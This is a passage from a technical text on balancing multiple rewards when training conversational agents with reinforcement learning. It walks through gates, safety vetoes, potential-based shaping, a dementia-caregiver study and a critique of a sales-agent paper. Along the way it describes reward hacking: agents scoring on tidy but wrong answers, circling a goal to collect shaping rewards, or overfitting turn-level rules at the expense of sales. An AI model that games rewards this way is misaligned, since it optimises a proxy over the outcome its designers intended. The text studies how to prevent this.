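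A drawback is that the size of the update now depends on the units of the rewards. Call 6 gets an advantage of 9.1, compared with 1.79 under GRPO, and would get about ten times as much if a sale were worth 100 points. Hu and colleagues used small rewards in their coding experiment, with maximum values between 0.05 and 0.6 for seven components such as valid syntax and passing all tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, models trained with CorrGRPO solved 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points more problems than those trained with GRPO across four model sizes. GDPO's results were within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points better at the largest. The main comparison leaves out Dr. GRPO, which also preserves the designer's scale between groups, so it is unclear how much of CorrGRPO's gain comes from the correlations and how much from no longer dividing by the standard deviation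 of the sum.

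## Gates, vetoes and better-placed turn rewards

Separate normalisation changes how much each reward counts but still adds the rewards together, so an agent can make up for a lost sale with enough tidy replies. A designer may not want to allow this trade-off, however the rewards are weighted. Gates and vetoes prevent it by restricting when a reward counts. Another option is to change what the turn-level reward measures.

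### Gates

A gate counts secondary rewards only to the extent that the agent reaches its goal:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + g(R_{\text{goal}})\,R_{\text{aux}}$$

$R_{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of the secondary rewards. The function $g$ is near 0 when the agent misses the goal and larger when it succeeds.

Verma adopted this rule for the Wikipedia search agent, whose training reward had stayed high while its answers got worse. Under a simple sum, the agent earned points for citing its sources and searching cheaply even if its answer was wrong. Verma argues that different weights would only have moved this loophole. The gated reward was

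$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,R_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $F_1$ measures the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The table works this out for invented answers. A tidy answer earns 0.8 in secondary rewards and an untidy one earns nothing.

| Answer | $F_1$ | Simple addition | Gate value | Total with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, tidy | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
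| Half right, untidy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Half right, tidy | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Right, untidy | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Right, tidy | 1 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 1.58 |

With simple addition, a tidy wrong answer beats an untidy one that is half right. The gate reverses this order.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer scores the same after ten wasted searches as after one. The penalties still apply to right answers, and if they push the secondary rewards below −1.37, a right answer scores worse than a wrong one. A designer who gates penalties should therefore cap their total.

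Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard switch, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO and PPO don't differentiate the reward, so the benefit must come from the graded scores, which are higher for a near miss than for a hopeless attempt. A café owner either buys or doesn't, so any gate on the sale works as a hard switch unless the company also gives partial credit, for instance when an owner asks for a written offer.

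Verma then changed the reward structure in several runs. An agent rewarded only for correct answers collapsed and made many redundant searches, so the secondary rewards were useful. An agent with all the components but no gate kept working, though less well. An agent with a gate of constant strength did worst. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training but isn't what prevents collapse. The summary of these runs describes the results without giving scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Tests of the individual components are also incomplete. The run without the reward for support in the text ran out of memory near step 618, and Verma paused the one without the cost penalty near step 250.

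Benchmark results don't settle whether the gate helps. Verma reports that the gated agent, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61.1% on the question set TriviaQA, compared with 58.7% for Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion. Averaged over six question sets, the gated agent scored 28.2%, below Search-R1's 33.9%. The book also reports the 61.1% score for a run that tested a clearer description of the search tool, so the score may not measure the effect of the gate at all.

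### When the gate stays shut

In the eight calls to one café owner, a gate leaves the six refusals with 0 points and the two sales with 15.5 and 16. GRPO then gives every refusal an advantage of −0.58 and the sales +1.70 and +1.77. Call 5, which had the best replies but no sale, gets the same advantage as the refusal with the clumsiest replies. A sale also adds more than the 10 points the company chose, because the call's turn-level rewards count only if it ends in a sale. Longer successful calls collect more of these rewards, so the company might average them instead of adding them up.

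If no call in a group ends in a sale, every call scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the reward. At a sale rate of 2%, this happens in 85% of groups of eight. A strict gate removes the turn-level signal when the agent has little else to learn from. Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier tasks before adding a gate. Sun and colleagues used a looser threshold to gate their software agent, which stopped stalling but still repaired almost nothing.

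For agents that fill in web forms, Verma proposes sorting the rewards by when they should count:

- Rewards for valid commands and safe behaviour, and penalties for repetition, always count.
- Rewards for progress count when a program can confirm a change in the state, such as a field that now holds the correct value. A click on the field is not enough.
- Rewards for efficiency count only after success or confirmed progress.

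For the café agent, the repetition penalty would always apply. The agent could earn a progress reward once the owner had named their current provider, and a reward for short replies only in calls with progress or a sale. The progress reward keeps some signal in groups without a sale, but it also brings back a proxy, since an agent could learn to collect providers' names and still never ask for the sale.

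### Rewarding changes in the user's state

A turn-level reward can also measure how a reply changes the user's state. Suppose a judge rates the café owner's interest from 0 to 3 after each exchange. If the company rewards the level of interest, an agent can earn 20 points by chatting for ten turns with an owner whose interest stays at 2. An agent talking to a hostile owner also starts at a disadvantage. If the company rewards the change in interest, the agent gains 1 point when interest rises from 1 to 2 and loses 1 point when it falls back, so repeating the cycle earns nothing.

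When an agent is rewarded for moving towards a goal, penalising it for moving away is essential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when such extra rewards are safe. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, such as the owner's interest. The designer adds

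$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in the return. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem states that every optimal policy for the new reward is also optimal for the original one, and vice versa. The reason is that the extra rewards change the best achievable return after an action by an amount that doesn't depend on the action:

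$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every possible reply to the owner loses the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best reply stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, because errors in the judge's estimate of the owner's interest may slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the best expected return from each state. Each reply's immediate reward would then show, on average, how much worse the reply was than the best possible one.

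### The end of the session

Conversations end, and the theorem then needs another condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a session of $N$ steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ the new one. The agent can't influence the starting state $s_0$, but it can influence the final state $s_N$. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent prefers the worthless ending by 1,000 to 110. The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever a session stops. For the café, the last reply then gives back whatever interest the agent had built up, and only the sale itself still counts.

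*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that when a whole answer gets one score, the potential differences add up to a bonus for its final state. With the final potential at 0, this bonus disappears. Without discounting, every call to the same owner then gets the same extra total, which GRPO subtracts. The extra rewards can therefore help GRPO only if each reply has its own advantage.

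Normalising each turn separately also breaks the guarantee, because it scales the changes differently at each turn. Multiplying all the changes by one fixed positive number would be harmless, since that only rescales $\Phi$. Suppose the changes in a group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at turn 3, and a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 at turn 4. An agent that lowers the owner's interest by one point at turn 3 and restores it at turn 4 scores −1 and then +3, while an agent that leaves it unchanged scores 0 and then −0.33.

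Estimates of the practical benefit vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the speed-up at 5 to 50 times when rewards are sparse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal speed-up in experiments with a humanoid robot. However, it also found that potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary extra rewards, which may matter more than speed to a designer trying to balance two rewards.

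### A caregiver agent for people with dementia

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined rewards for changes in the user's state with a safety veto. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk to simulated people with dementia. Each conversation had a care task, such as taking medicine or going to bed, and a factual conflict, such as a patient wrongly believing they had already taken their pills. They used 1,000 scenarios for training and 200 for testing, with ten conversations per scenario and at most ten turns per conversation.

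The patient simulator, DemMA, is a language model that produces the patient's words along with labels for behaviour, such as crying, smiling or pushing the caregiver away. Fixed rules convert these labels, together with certain words the patient uses, into two scores from 0 to 3. Crying gives a distress score of 3 unless positive signs such as smiling offset it. For resistance, physical refusal scores 3, verbal refusal 2, hesitation 1 and acceptance 0. The turn-level rewards are the falls in distress $D$ and resistance $R$ since the previous turn:

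$$r^D_t = D_{t-1} - D_t, \qquad r^R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

The emotional-support method MICA also rewards changes in a user's state, but it needs a judge model to assess them. Here the simulator supplies the labels. A judge model scores each conversation only after it ends, giving three session-level rewards: one each for progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state.

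The method, T²-GRPO, ranks each reward within the group instead of dividing by its standard deviation. With $N$ conversations, the score is

$$\text{score} = 2\cdot\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1} - 1$$

so the worst conversation gets −1 and the best +1, and ties share their average rank. For turn-level rewards, the comparison covers conversations at the same turn. Suppose one patient in ten calms down by a point and the other nine don't change. Ordinary normalisation gives +3 to the first and −0.33 to the rest, while ranking gives +1 and −0.11. Song and colleagues chose ranking because most changes are zero, and a single exception would otherwise penalise all the ties. In this case ranking only shrinks the scores to a third, which reduces that penalty but doesn't remove it.

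Ranking also discards the size of a change. For example, an agent might raise a patient's distress by three points in one reply and lower it by one point in each of the next three, while the other nine patients stay the same. The changes would add up to 0, but the ranks would add up to +2. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ranking makes the theorem's guarantee only approximate.

Their method also departs from the theorem by leaving the final potential in place, which adds a bonus for a calm ending, and by crediting each reply only with its own immediate change. The reply that upset the patient in the example would therefore still get −1, so the agent wouldn't learn the cycle as a whole. But a reply that causes brief distress for a later benefit, such as gently correcting a mistake about medication, gets the same −1, which only the session-level rewards can offset.

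### The safety veto

A second judgement of each conversation checks for four kinds of serious violation:

- agreeing with a dangerous plan
- proposing something harmful
- permitting a dangerous act
- coercing a patient who is already distressed

The three session-level ranks and two turn-level ranks add up to a performance advantage between −5 and +5. The veto then sets

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A^{\text{session}}_i + A^{\text{turn}}_{i,t} & \text{if conversation } i \text{ is safe} \\ -16 & \text{if it contains a violation} \end{cases}$$

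No amount of kindness or progress can offset a violation, since even the worst safe reply scores at least −5.

A penalty that GDPO normalises like any other reward lacks this property. If one conversation in ten contains a violation, that conversation's normalised safety score is −3. If five do, each of them scores only −1, which good scores on other rewards can easily outweigh. The penalty weakens as violations become more common, and a larger coefficient doesn't help because normalisation cancels the coefficient.

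However, the veto penalises every reply in the conversation, including good ones before the violation. A false alarm from the judge has the same effect. If all ten conversations contain violations, they all get −16, so the rewards give no information about how to avoid a violation.

### Results and ablations

The table gives average results on the test scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the quality of care and language from 0 to 1.

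| Model or training | Quality of care | Quality of dialogue | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 0.66 | 0.84 | 8.9% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.47 | 0.60 | 22.4% |
| Imitation of good dialogues | 0.57 | 0.67 | 14.1% |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 0.70 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

GDPO used the same rewards as T²-GRPO but summed the turn-level changes in each conversation into one score, so every reply in a conversation got the same advantage. Song and colleagues then added the three parts of their method to GDPO one at a time and in pairs. The middle column shows the part of the care score that rates how well the agent handled the patient's feelings.

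| Added to GDPO | Quality of care | Patient's feelings | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.71 | 7.6% |
| Ranking | 0.77 | 0.73 | 7.4% |
| Separate credit for each turn | 0.78 | 0.81 | 7.1% |
| Veto | 0.72 | 0.69 | 2.8% |
| Ranking and turn credit | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6.8% |
| Ranking and veto | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.4% |
| Turn credit and veto | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2.2% |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

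Almost all of the fall in violations comes from the veto, which slightly lowers the quality of care when added alone. Turn credit improves the handling of patients' feelings most, and ranking adds a smaller gain to overall care. Together, turn credit and ranking match the full method's care score without the veto. Song and colleagues used three random seeds but report no spread between them, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain turn credit's effect on the patients' feelings score, which rose from 0.71 to 0.81.

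### Models as patients and judges

The same simulator played the patients in training and testing, so an agent that had learned its quirks would also do well in the test. The measure of patients' feelings is also close to what the turn-level rewards encourage. Song and colleagues asked three people with caregiving or clinical experience to label 300 patient turns. Their majority label exactly matched the simulator's in 78.6% of cases for distress and 81.2% for resistance. The turn-level reward depends on the change between two labels, so it is noisier than these figures suggest. If the errors are independent, both distress labels are right only about 62% of the time.

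The judges were models too, though the training rewards came from a Qwen model and the test scores from Claude. When DeepSeek-V3.2 rescored 2,000 conversations from the trained agent, it disagreed with the Qwen judge about safety in 2.4% of them. That is slightly more than the agent's 2.1% violation rate, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap between that rate and GDPO's 7.6% is larger than the disagreement rate.

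Six caregivers and four other experts compared T²-GRPO's responses with those of other models in the same dialogue contexts, with three of them voting on each of 400 pairs. They preferred T²-GRPO overall but agreed only moderately. They agreed least in comparisons with GPT-5.4, where some valued natural language more and others valued calming the patient more. Claude's scores matched the human majority in 81.3% of pairs and favored the opposite winner in 6%. This supports the judge's ratings, but the evaluators read written responses, so the comparison doesn't test the agent with patients. Song and colleagues intend the agent for research and for training caregivers, not for clinical use.

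### Choosing a repair

A developer should first rule out a faulty reward, because rebalancing can't fix one. They can combine several of the other repairs, as in the caregiver agent.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An independent quality score falls even when the agent trains on the turn-level reward alone | Rewrite that reward | New loopholes may appear |
| The main reward dominates, as the designer intended | Keep the weights and collect more calls per batch | More computation |
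| The rewards have arbitrary units and all should count | Normalise them separately, then apply weights | The exchange rate shifts as their spreads change |
| The designer chose the exchange rate, but it shifts between groups | Keep the raw sum and stop dividing by each group's standard deviation | Update size depends on the rewards' units |
| The agent collects turn-level rewards but neglects a goal it can reach | Gate the turn-level rewards | No signal from groups without a success |
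| The agent almost never reaches the goal | Start with supervised training or reward confirmed progress | The agent may pursue progress for its own sake |
| The agent stalls or repeats a cycle to collect rewards | Reward changes in the user's state, with a final potential of 0 | Needs a measure of that state and separate credit for each reply |
| Good and bad replies in a session get the same credit | Compute an advantage for each reply | Needs informative turn-level rewards or a good value model |
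| The agent breaks a hard constraint to earn other rewards | Veto the session | A false alarm penalises every reply in it |

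## Judging a claimed repair in the sales-agent experiment

A repair can look effective in a published experiment because of something else that changed at the same time. It can be hard to tell whether this happened, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, who named the problem of gradient dominance. They used their method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), to train an agent to make sales calls, and reported more sales and far less repetition than with GRPO. The preprint and the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, give the same results.

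### The simulator and the rewards

The agent started as a proprietary model already trained on 31,000 anonymised sales dialogues. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model to play the customer, using 10,000 high-quality samples from online conversations. They gave each simulated customer a persona, such as price-sensitive or skeptical.

The café agent's length and repetition rewards are simplified versions of the turn-level reward in this experiment:

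$$r_t = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(\ell_t - 30)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if the reply passes the gate} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length of the reply in tokens. A reply of exactly 30 tokens earns 1 point, and shorter or longer ones earn less. Yang and colleagues don't give $\sigma$, which determines how quickly the reward falls.

The gate has two tests. The first measures repetition within the reply and word overlap with the previous three turns, with a limit of 0.4. The second measures similarity to a library of standard sales scripts, with a limit of 0.85. As printed, the formula accepts a reply that passes either test, so an agent could repeat itself freely as long as it avoided the scripts. The description suggests a reply must pass both. It is unclear which rule the training code used, and this matters because less repetition is one of the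 main claimed results.

The session-level reward is

$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha\, C - \beta\, V$$

where $C$ is 1 if a language model judges that the customer intends to buy and 0 otherwise. $V$ adds up penalties for prohibited terms and false promises. The compliance score in the results is $100 - V$.

Yang and colleagues don't report $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so readers can't calculate how much a sale was worth. The session-level reward could itself be unbalanced. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, reducing violations by ten points would be worth as much as a sale. DuCA wouldn't correct this, because it treats the session-level reward as a single quantity.

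### Two value estimates and HIAN

DuCA uses PPO, but with two value estimates instead of one. One predicts the remaining turn-level rewards and the other predicts the session-level reward. The method runs generalized advantage estimation separately for each, so every reply gets two advantages. Horizon-Independent Advantage Normalization (HIAN) then normalises each advantage over the mini-batch and adds them:

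$$A_t = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A^{\text{turn}}_t - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A^{\text{session}}_t - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Both weights are 1 in the main experiment. GDPO also scales rewards separately, but it compares calls within a group and has no value model.

Dividing summed rewards by one shared number doesn't change the balance between them, but HIAN does, as its formula shows when both weights are 1 and the means are left out:

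$$A_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}\left(A^{\text{session}}_t + \frac{\sigma_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}\,A^{\text{turn}}_t\right)$$

HIAN therefore works like a plain sum in which the turn-level advantage has an extra weight, $\sigma_{\text{session}}/\sigma_{\text{turn}}$, recalculated for every batch. It strengthens the turn-level rewards when session-level advantages vary more than turn-level advantages, and weakens them when session-level advantages vary less.

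Yang and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for the session-level reward, so the reward for a sale reaches the first reply undiscounted. For the turn-level reward, the main text gives 0.99 and 0.95, but the appendix gives 1 for both. This discrepancy affects what a comparison with and without HIAN can test. If both rewards use the same settings, and the value prediction for the summed reward equals the sum of the two separate predictions, then the advantage of the summed reward equals the sum of the two advantages. Removing HIAN then changes only the scaling. If the settings differ, merging the rewards also changes how much later turn-level rewards count toward an earlier reply's advantage.

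### The main results

Yang and colleagues compared DuCA with four other ways of training the same starting model and with two general-purpose models. A language model judged calls from a held-out test set. Identity detection is presumably the share of calls in which the customer notices that the caller is a machine.

| Model or training | Conversion | Compliance | Turns per call | Repetition between turns | Identity detection |
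|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.85% | 65.13 | 9.85 | 1.01% | 2.50% |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 19.99% | 70.17 | 9.27 | 23.13% | 5.92% |
| Imitation of sales dialogues | 22.23% | 59.11 | 11.41 | 35.87% | 10.59% |
| REINFORCE++ | 21.51% | 61.32 | 11.18 | 30.17% | 9.99% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 12.49 | 15.29% | 9.28% |
| GDPO | 22.51% | 68.53 | 12.19 | 17.22% | 8.41% |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 9.91 | 2.71% | 6.11% |

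DuCA has the highest conversion rate, 1.56 percentage points above GRPO's. This is a relative improvement of 6.82%, as the abstract reports. The reported 82.28% fall in repetition also matches the table.

The abstract lists a 27.35% fall in identity detection alongside these two figures, but that fall is relative to GDPO, while the other two are relative to GRPO. Against GRPO the fall would be 34.2%, so the mix-up understates DuCA's result. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues compare DuCA's call length with that of REINFORCE++ and its compliance with that of the imitation model. Each calculation is correct, but the changing baselines make it hard to see how DuCA compares with any one method.

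DuCA trails GDPO by 1.81 points on compliance and LongCat-Flash-Chat by 3.45. The text reports compliance of up to 77.23% for the general-purpose models, but the highest score in the table is 70.17%. DeepSeek-R1, with no sales training, converts almost as many customers as GRPO. It has lower repetition between turns and lower identity detection than DuCA, but much higher repetition within a reply, at 35.19% compared with 4.20%.

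### What happens without HIAN

Yang and colleagues also trained a version that adds the rewards in the usual way instead of using HIAN, and it still converted 24.13% of customers. HIAN therefore accounts for 0.31 of the 1.56-point gain over GRPO, or about a fifth. Repetition between turns was lower without HIAN (1.68%) than with it (2.71%), so HIAN explains none of the improvement in repetition.

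The second comparison is between GRPO, which normalises the summed reward, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table shows what changed with separate normalisation in each case.

| Measure | GRPO → GDPO | DuCA without HIAN → full DuCA |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 22.88% → 22.51% | 24.13% → 24.44% |
| Compliance | 65.40 → 68.53 | 64.09 → 66.72 |
| Identity detection | 9.28% → 8.41% | 7.35% → 6.11% |
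| Repetition between turns | 15.29% → 17.22% | 1.68% → 2.71% |
| Repetition within a turn | 5.48% → 6.48% | 1.87% → 4.20% |

In both comparisons, separate normalisation coincided with better compliance, lower identity detection and slightly more repetition. Conversion fell in one comparison and rose in the other, so the evidence for HIAN is stronger for compliance than for sales.

The remaining four-fifths of the conversion gain must come from other differences between DuCA and GRPO, or from chance. The value estimates are a plausible cause, since they let the algorithm evaluate each reply according to the state of the conversation, but the version without HIAN may not have kept them. The appendix labels this version "rpp_baseline", which looks like an abbreviation of REINFORCE++. The main table includes a REINFORCE++ agent trained on summed rewards, which converted only 21.51% of customers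 and had 30.17% repetition between turns. Both runs used summed rewards, so they must differ in some other way, which Yang and colleagues don't identify.

A third version was trained only on single turns, with a weighted sum of compliance and conversion scores as its reward. It converted 21.64% of customers, fewer than the imitation model, and repetition between turns rose to 41.75%. Training on whole conversations seems to matter much more than HIAN, though this version also used a different reward.

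### Which reward was dominant?

In the abstract, Yang and colleagues describe session-level rewards overwhelming turn-level ones. They describe the opposite when discussing the training curves and the version without HIAN, saying that turn-level rewards dilute or dominate the signal from sales. Both can happen, even in the same run.

Changes in the turn-level rewards are more likely than changes in the sale rate to have altered which reward dominates, since the final conversion rates here all lie between about 21% and 25%. Suppose a call has ten replies, each earning 1 point if it passes the gate and −2 if it fails. If 30% of replies fail, independently of one another, the turn-level total has a variance of $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 3^2 = 18.9$. A sale worth 10 points has almost the same variance, 18.75, when a quarter of calls succeed. If only 3% of replies fail, the turn-level variance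 drops to 2.6, about a seventh of the sale's. The session-level reward would then dominate because the agent had learned to stop repeating itself.

The value of a sale could change which reward varies more. At 1 point per sale, the turn-level rewards would vary more than the sale reward throughout, and at 100 points they would vary less. The missing $\alpha$ therefore matters a lot, and the compliance penalty adds another unknown.

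The two descriptions can also refer to different things, one to single updates and the other to what the agent learns over many updates. Sales are noisy, so the session-level reward may account for most of the size of each update without pushing the agent consistently in any direction. The turn-level rule about repetition gives a smaller but steadier push, so it could still determine most of what the agent learns over time.

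The results without HIAN fit turn-level dominance better than session-level dominance. When HIAN was added, repetition rose, and conversion and compliance, the two parts of the session-level reward, improved. If session-level rewards had outweighed the repetition penalty, adding HIAN should have reduced repetition. These changes would follow if HIAN had weakened the turn-level rewards, but one run of each version can't establish that it did.

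### The training curves

The compliance curves show REINFORCE++ and GRPO improving quickly at first. GRPO then becomes unstable, and REINFORCE++ drops sharply after step 35. Yang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agents overfit to the turn-level rules and neglect sales.

The final results don't support this reading for REINFORCE++. An agent that had learned to exploit the turn-level rules should rarely repeat itself, but this one still had 30.17% repetition between turns, compared with 35.87% before reinforcement learning. It might have exploited the length reward, but Yang and colleagues don't report reply lengths. The agent in the table also scores above the imitation model on compliance, so it may come from a checkpoint before the drop, but the paper doesn't identify the checkpoints.

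GDPO reached slightly higher compliance than DuCA after step 50, but Yang and colleagues describe a "strategic collapse" in its conversion rate. That is a strong term, since GDPO's conversion rate in the table is 22.51%, slightly above the imitation model's 22.23%.

The version without HIAN followed full DuCA closely at first, then varied more and failed to hold its peak conversion after step 60. This is the most direct evidence that HIAN makes training more stable. But it comes from the last part of a single run, and the length of that run is unclear because the appendix gives a maximum of 70 training steps but describes these curves as covering 80.

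### Chance and the judge

Yang and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different seeds, or how many test calls they used. If the calls are independent, each agent would need about 5,700 of them to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 1.56 points. To reduce it to the 0.31 points attributed to HIAN, each would need about 147,000. Testing both agents on the same simulated customers could reduce the number of calls needed, but it wouldn't remove the variation between training runs.

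The conversion rate also depends on a language model's judgement, both in the training reward and in the final test. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models sort real marketing dialogues into five levels of buying intent, from insulting to clear intent to buy. GPT-4o chose the right level for 69.6% of the Chinese dialogues, or 78.4% when given ten worked examples, while a small classifier trained on expert labels reached 93.5%. The judge in the DuCA experiment has an easier task, because it only makes a yes-or-no judgement, and it may be better than GPT-4o.

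Even a good judge could distort such a small difference, though. Suppose an agent makes a sale in 20% of calls and the judge wrongly counts 5% of refusals as sales. If training teaches the agent to end refused calls on a friendlier note, and the judge then miscounts 7% of them, the measured conversion rate rises by 1.6 points, as much as DuCA's whole gain over GRPO, even though the agent makes no more sales.

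### Does the simulator behave like real customers?

Yang and colleagues tested their simulator in three ways. First, GPT-4.1 rated the simulator and people on seven criteria, such as tone and consistency with the assigned persona. The simulator averaged 4.897 out of 5 and the people 4.885. These ratings measure how well a customer plays a role. Both averages are so close to the maximum that the difference means little.

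In the second test, three senior sales experts judged whether the customer in each of 250 excerpts was a person or a simulator. Half the excerpts came from conversations between people. The experts recognised only 36% of the human customers, mistook 52% for the simulator and couldn't decide on the other 12%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator is realistic, but they don't report how often the experts recognised the simulator. If that rate were also 52%, the experts couldn't tell simulated customers from human ones, but if it were 90%, they could, even though they misjudged many people.

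The third test is the most relevant. Across 50 combinations of product category and persona, the simulator's predicted conversion had a correlation of 0.97 with the real conversion rate in outbound calls. With 50 independent points, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.95 to 0.98, so chance is not the main concern.

The correlation compares conversion rates across products and personas, not across agents. Suppose one product sells in 10% of calls and another in 40%, whoever makes the call. A simulator that reproduces this difference will correlate well with reality, even if it responds to a pushy agent in the wrong way. A simulator that doubled every conversion rate would also correlate perfectly. Yang and colleagues conclude that improvements in the simulator are "highly likely" to carry over to real sales, but that requires the simulator to rank agents correctly, which this correlation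 doesn't test. They also don't report whether the simulator had learned from conversations about the same products.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, notes that models' scores with two simulated customers correlated at only 0.24 on the English part of Su and colleagues' benchmark. At least one of these simulated customers must therefore be a poor guide to which model sells best.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found an error that could favour particular sales tactics. The study used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A simulator received the start of each sampled conversation and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

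On average, the simulated messages showed 0.40 points too much interest for customers who didn't pay, but only 0.09 points too much for those who eventually did. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so an agent trained on the simulated customers would learn to pitch too much.

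Telling the simulator that it could lose interest brought the average error close to zero, but it lowered the interest of buyers and non-buyers by about the same amount. Simulated non-buyers were then only 0.10 points too interested, while simulated buyers were 0.19 points too resistant, so the gap between the two errors barely changed. A simulator can match customers on average and still be wrong about which ones will leave. Chen tested only prompted simulators, whereas Yang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on real conversations, so the same error may be smaller in their simulator.

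*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) suggests that fine-tuning the simulator does help. In its experiment, 283 people used writing tasks to compare general conversational assistants that differed only in the simulator used to train them. People preferred an assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

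But fine-tuning a simulator does not guarantee that it will behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with general-purpose models as customers. With four specialised simulators, fine-tuned to behave like people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people, and the simulators' overall behaviour was no closer to people's than the general-purpose models' was. Unlike the simulator for DuCA, none of the four had been trained on conversations from the setting in which it was used.

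### An experiment that would isolate HIAN

A clean test would keep the starting model, simulator, rewards, value estimates and discount settings the same, and change only how the two advantages are combined. It would need three versions:

- **Plain sum:** add the advantages with the designer's weights, then normalise the result.
- **HIAN:** normalise each advantage separately, then add them.
- **Fixed weight:** multiply the turn-level advantages by a constant, the average of $\sigma_{\text{session}}/\sigma_{\text{turn}}$ in the HIAN runs, then add and normalise as in the plain sum.

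If HIAN and the fixed weight did equally well, HIAN's benefit would come from a better balance between the rewards, which a designer could get by choosing a better weight once. If HIAN did better, recalculating the weight during training would itself help. Repeating all three versions with a single advantage for each call would show how much of the benefit comes from judging replies individually.

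The developers should publish $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and log both standard deviations for every batch. The ratio of the standard deviations would show whether HIAN was strengthening or weakening the turn-level rewards, and whether this changed during training.

The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. If the standard deviation were 1 percentage point, Verma's formula would give about seven runs per version to detect a difference of 1.56 points reliably, but 163 to detect 0.31. A team that could do only seven runs per version could still learn whether HIAN has a substantial effect on sales.

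The finished agents should then be tested with a simulator and a judge that were not used in training. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with the simplest role-playing simulator and another with the fine-tuned simulator. When the role-playing simulator acted as the user, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned simulator did, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, a difference that testing on the role-playing simulator alone would have hidden.

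Only a randomised trial with real customers could show whether HIAN increases sales. Tannenbaum describes such a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company. The trial randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to Javo, a general-purpose model or no agent. The two agents had the same interface, tools and instructions, so only the model differed. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher, in relative terms, than the general-purpose model's. The company has an interest in this result, but the design would suit a test of HIAN.

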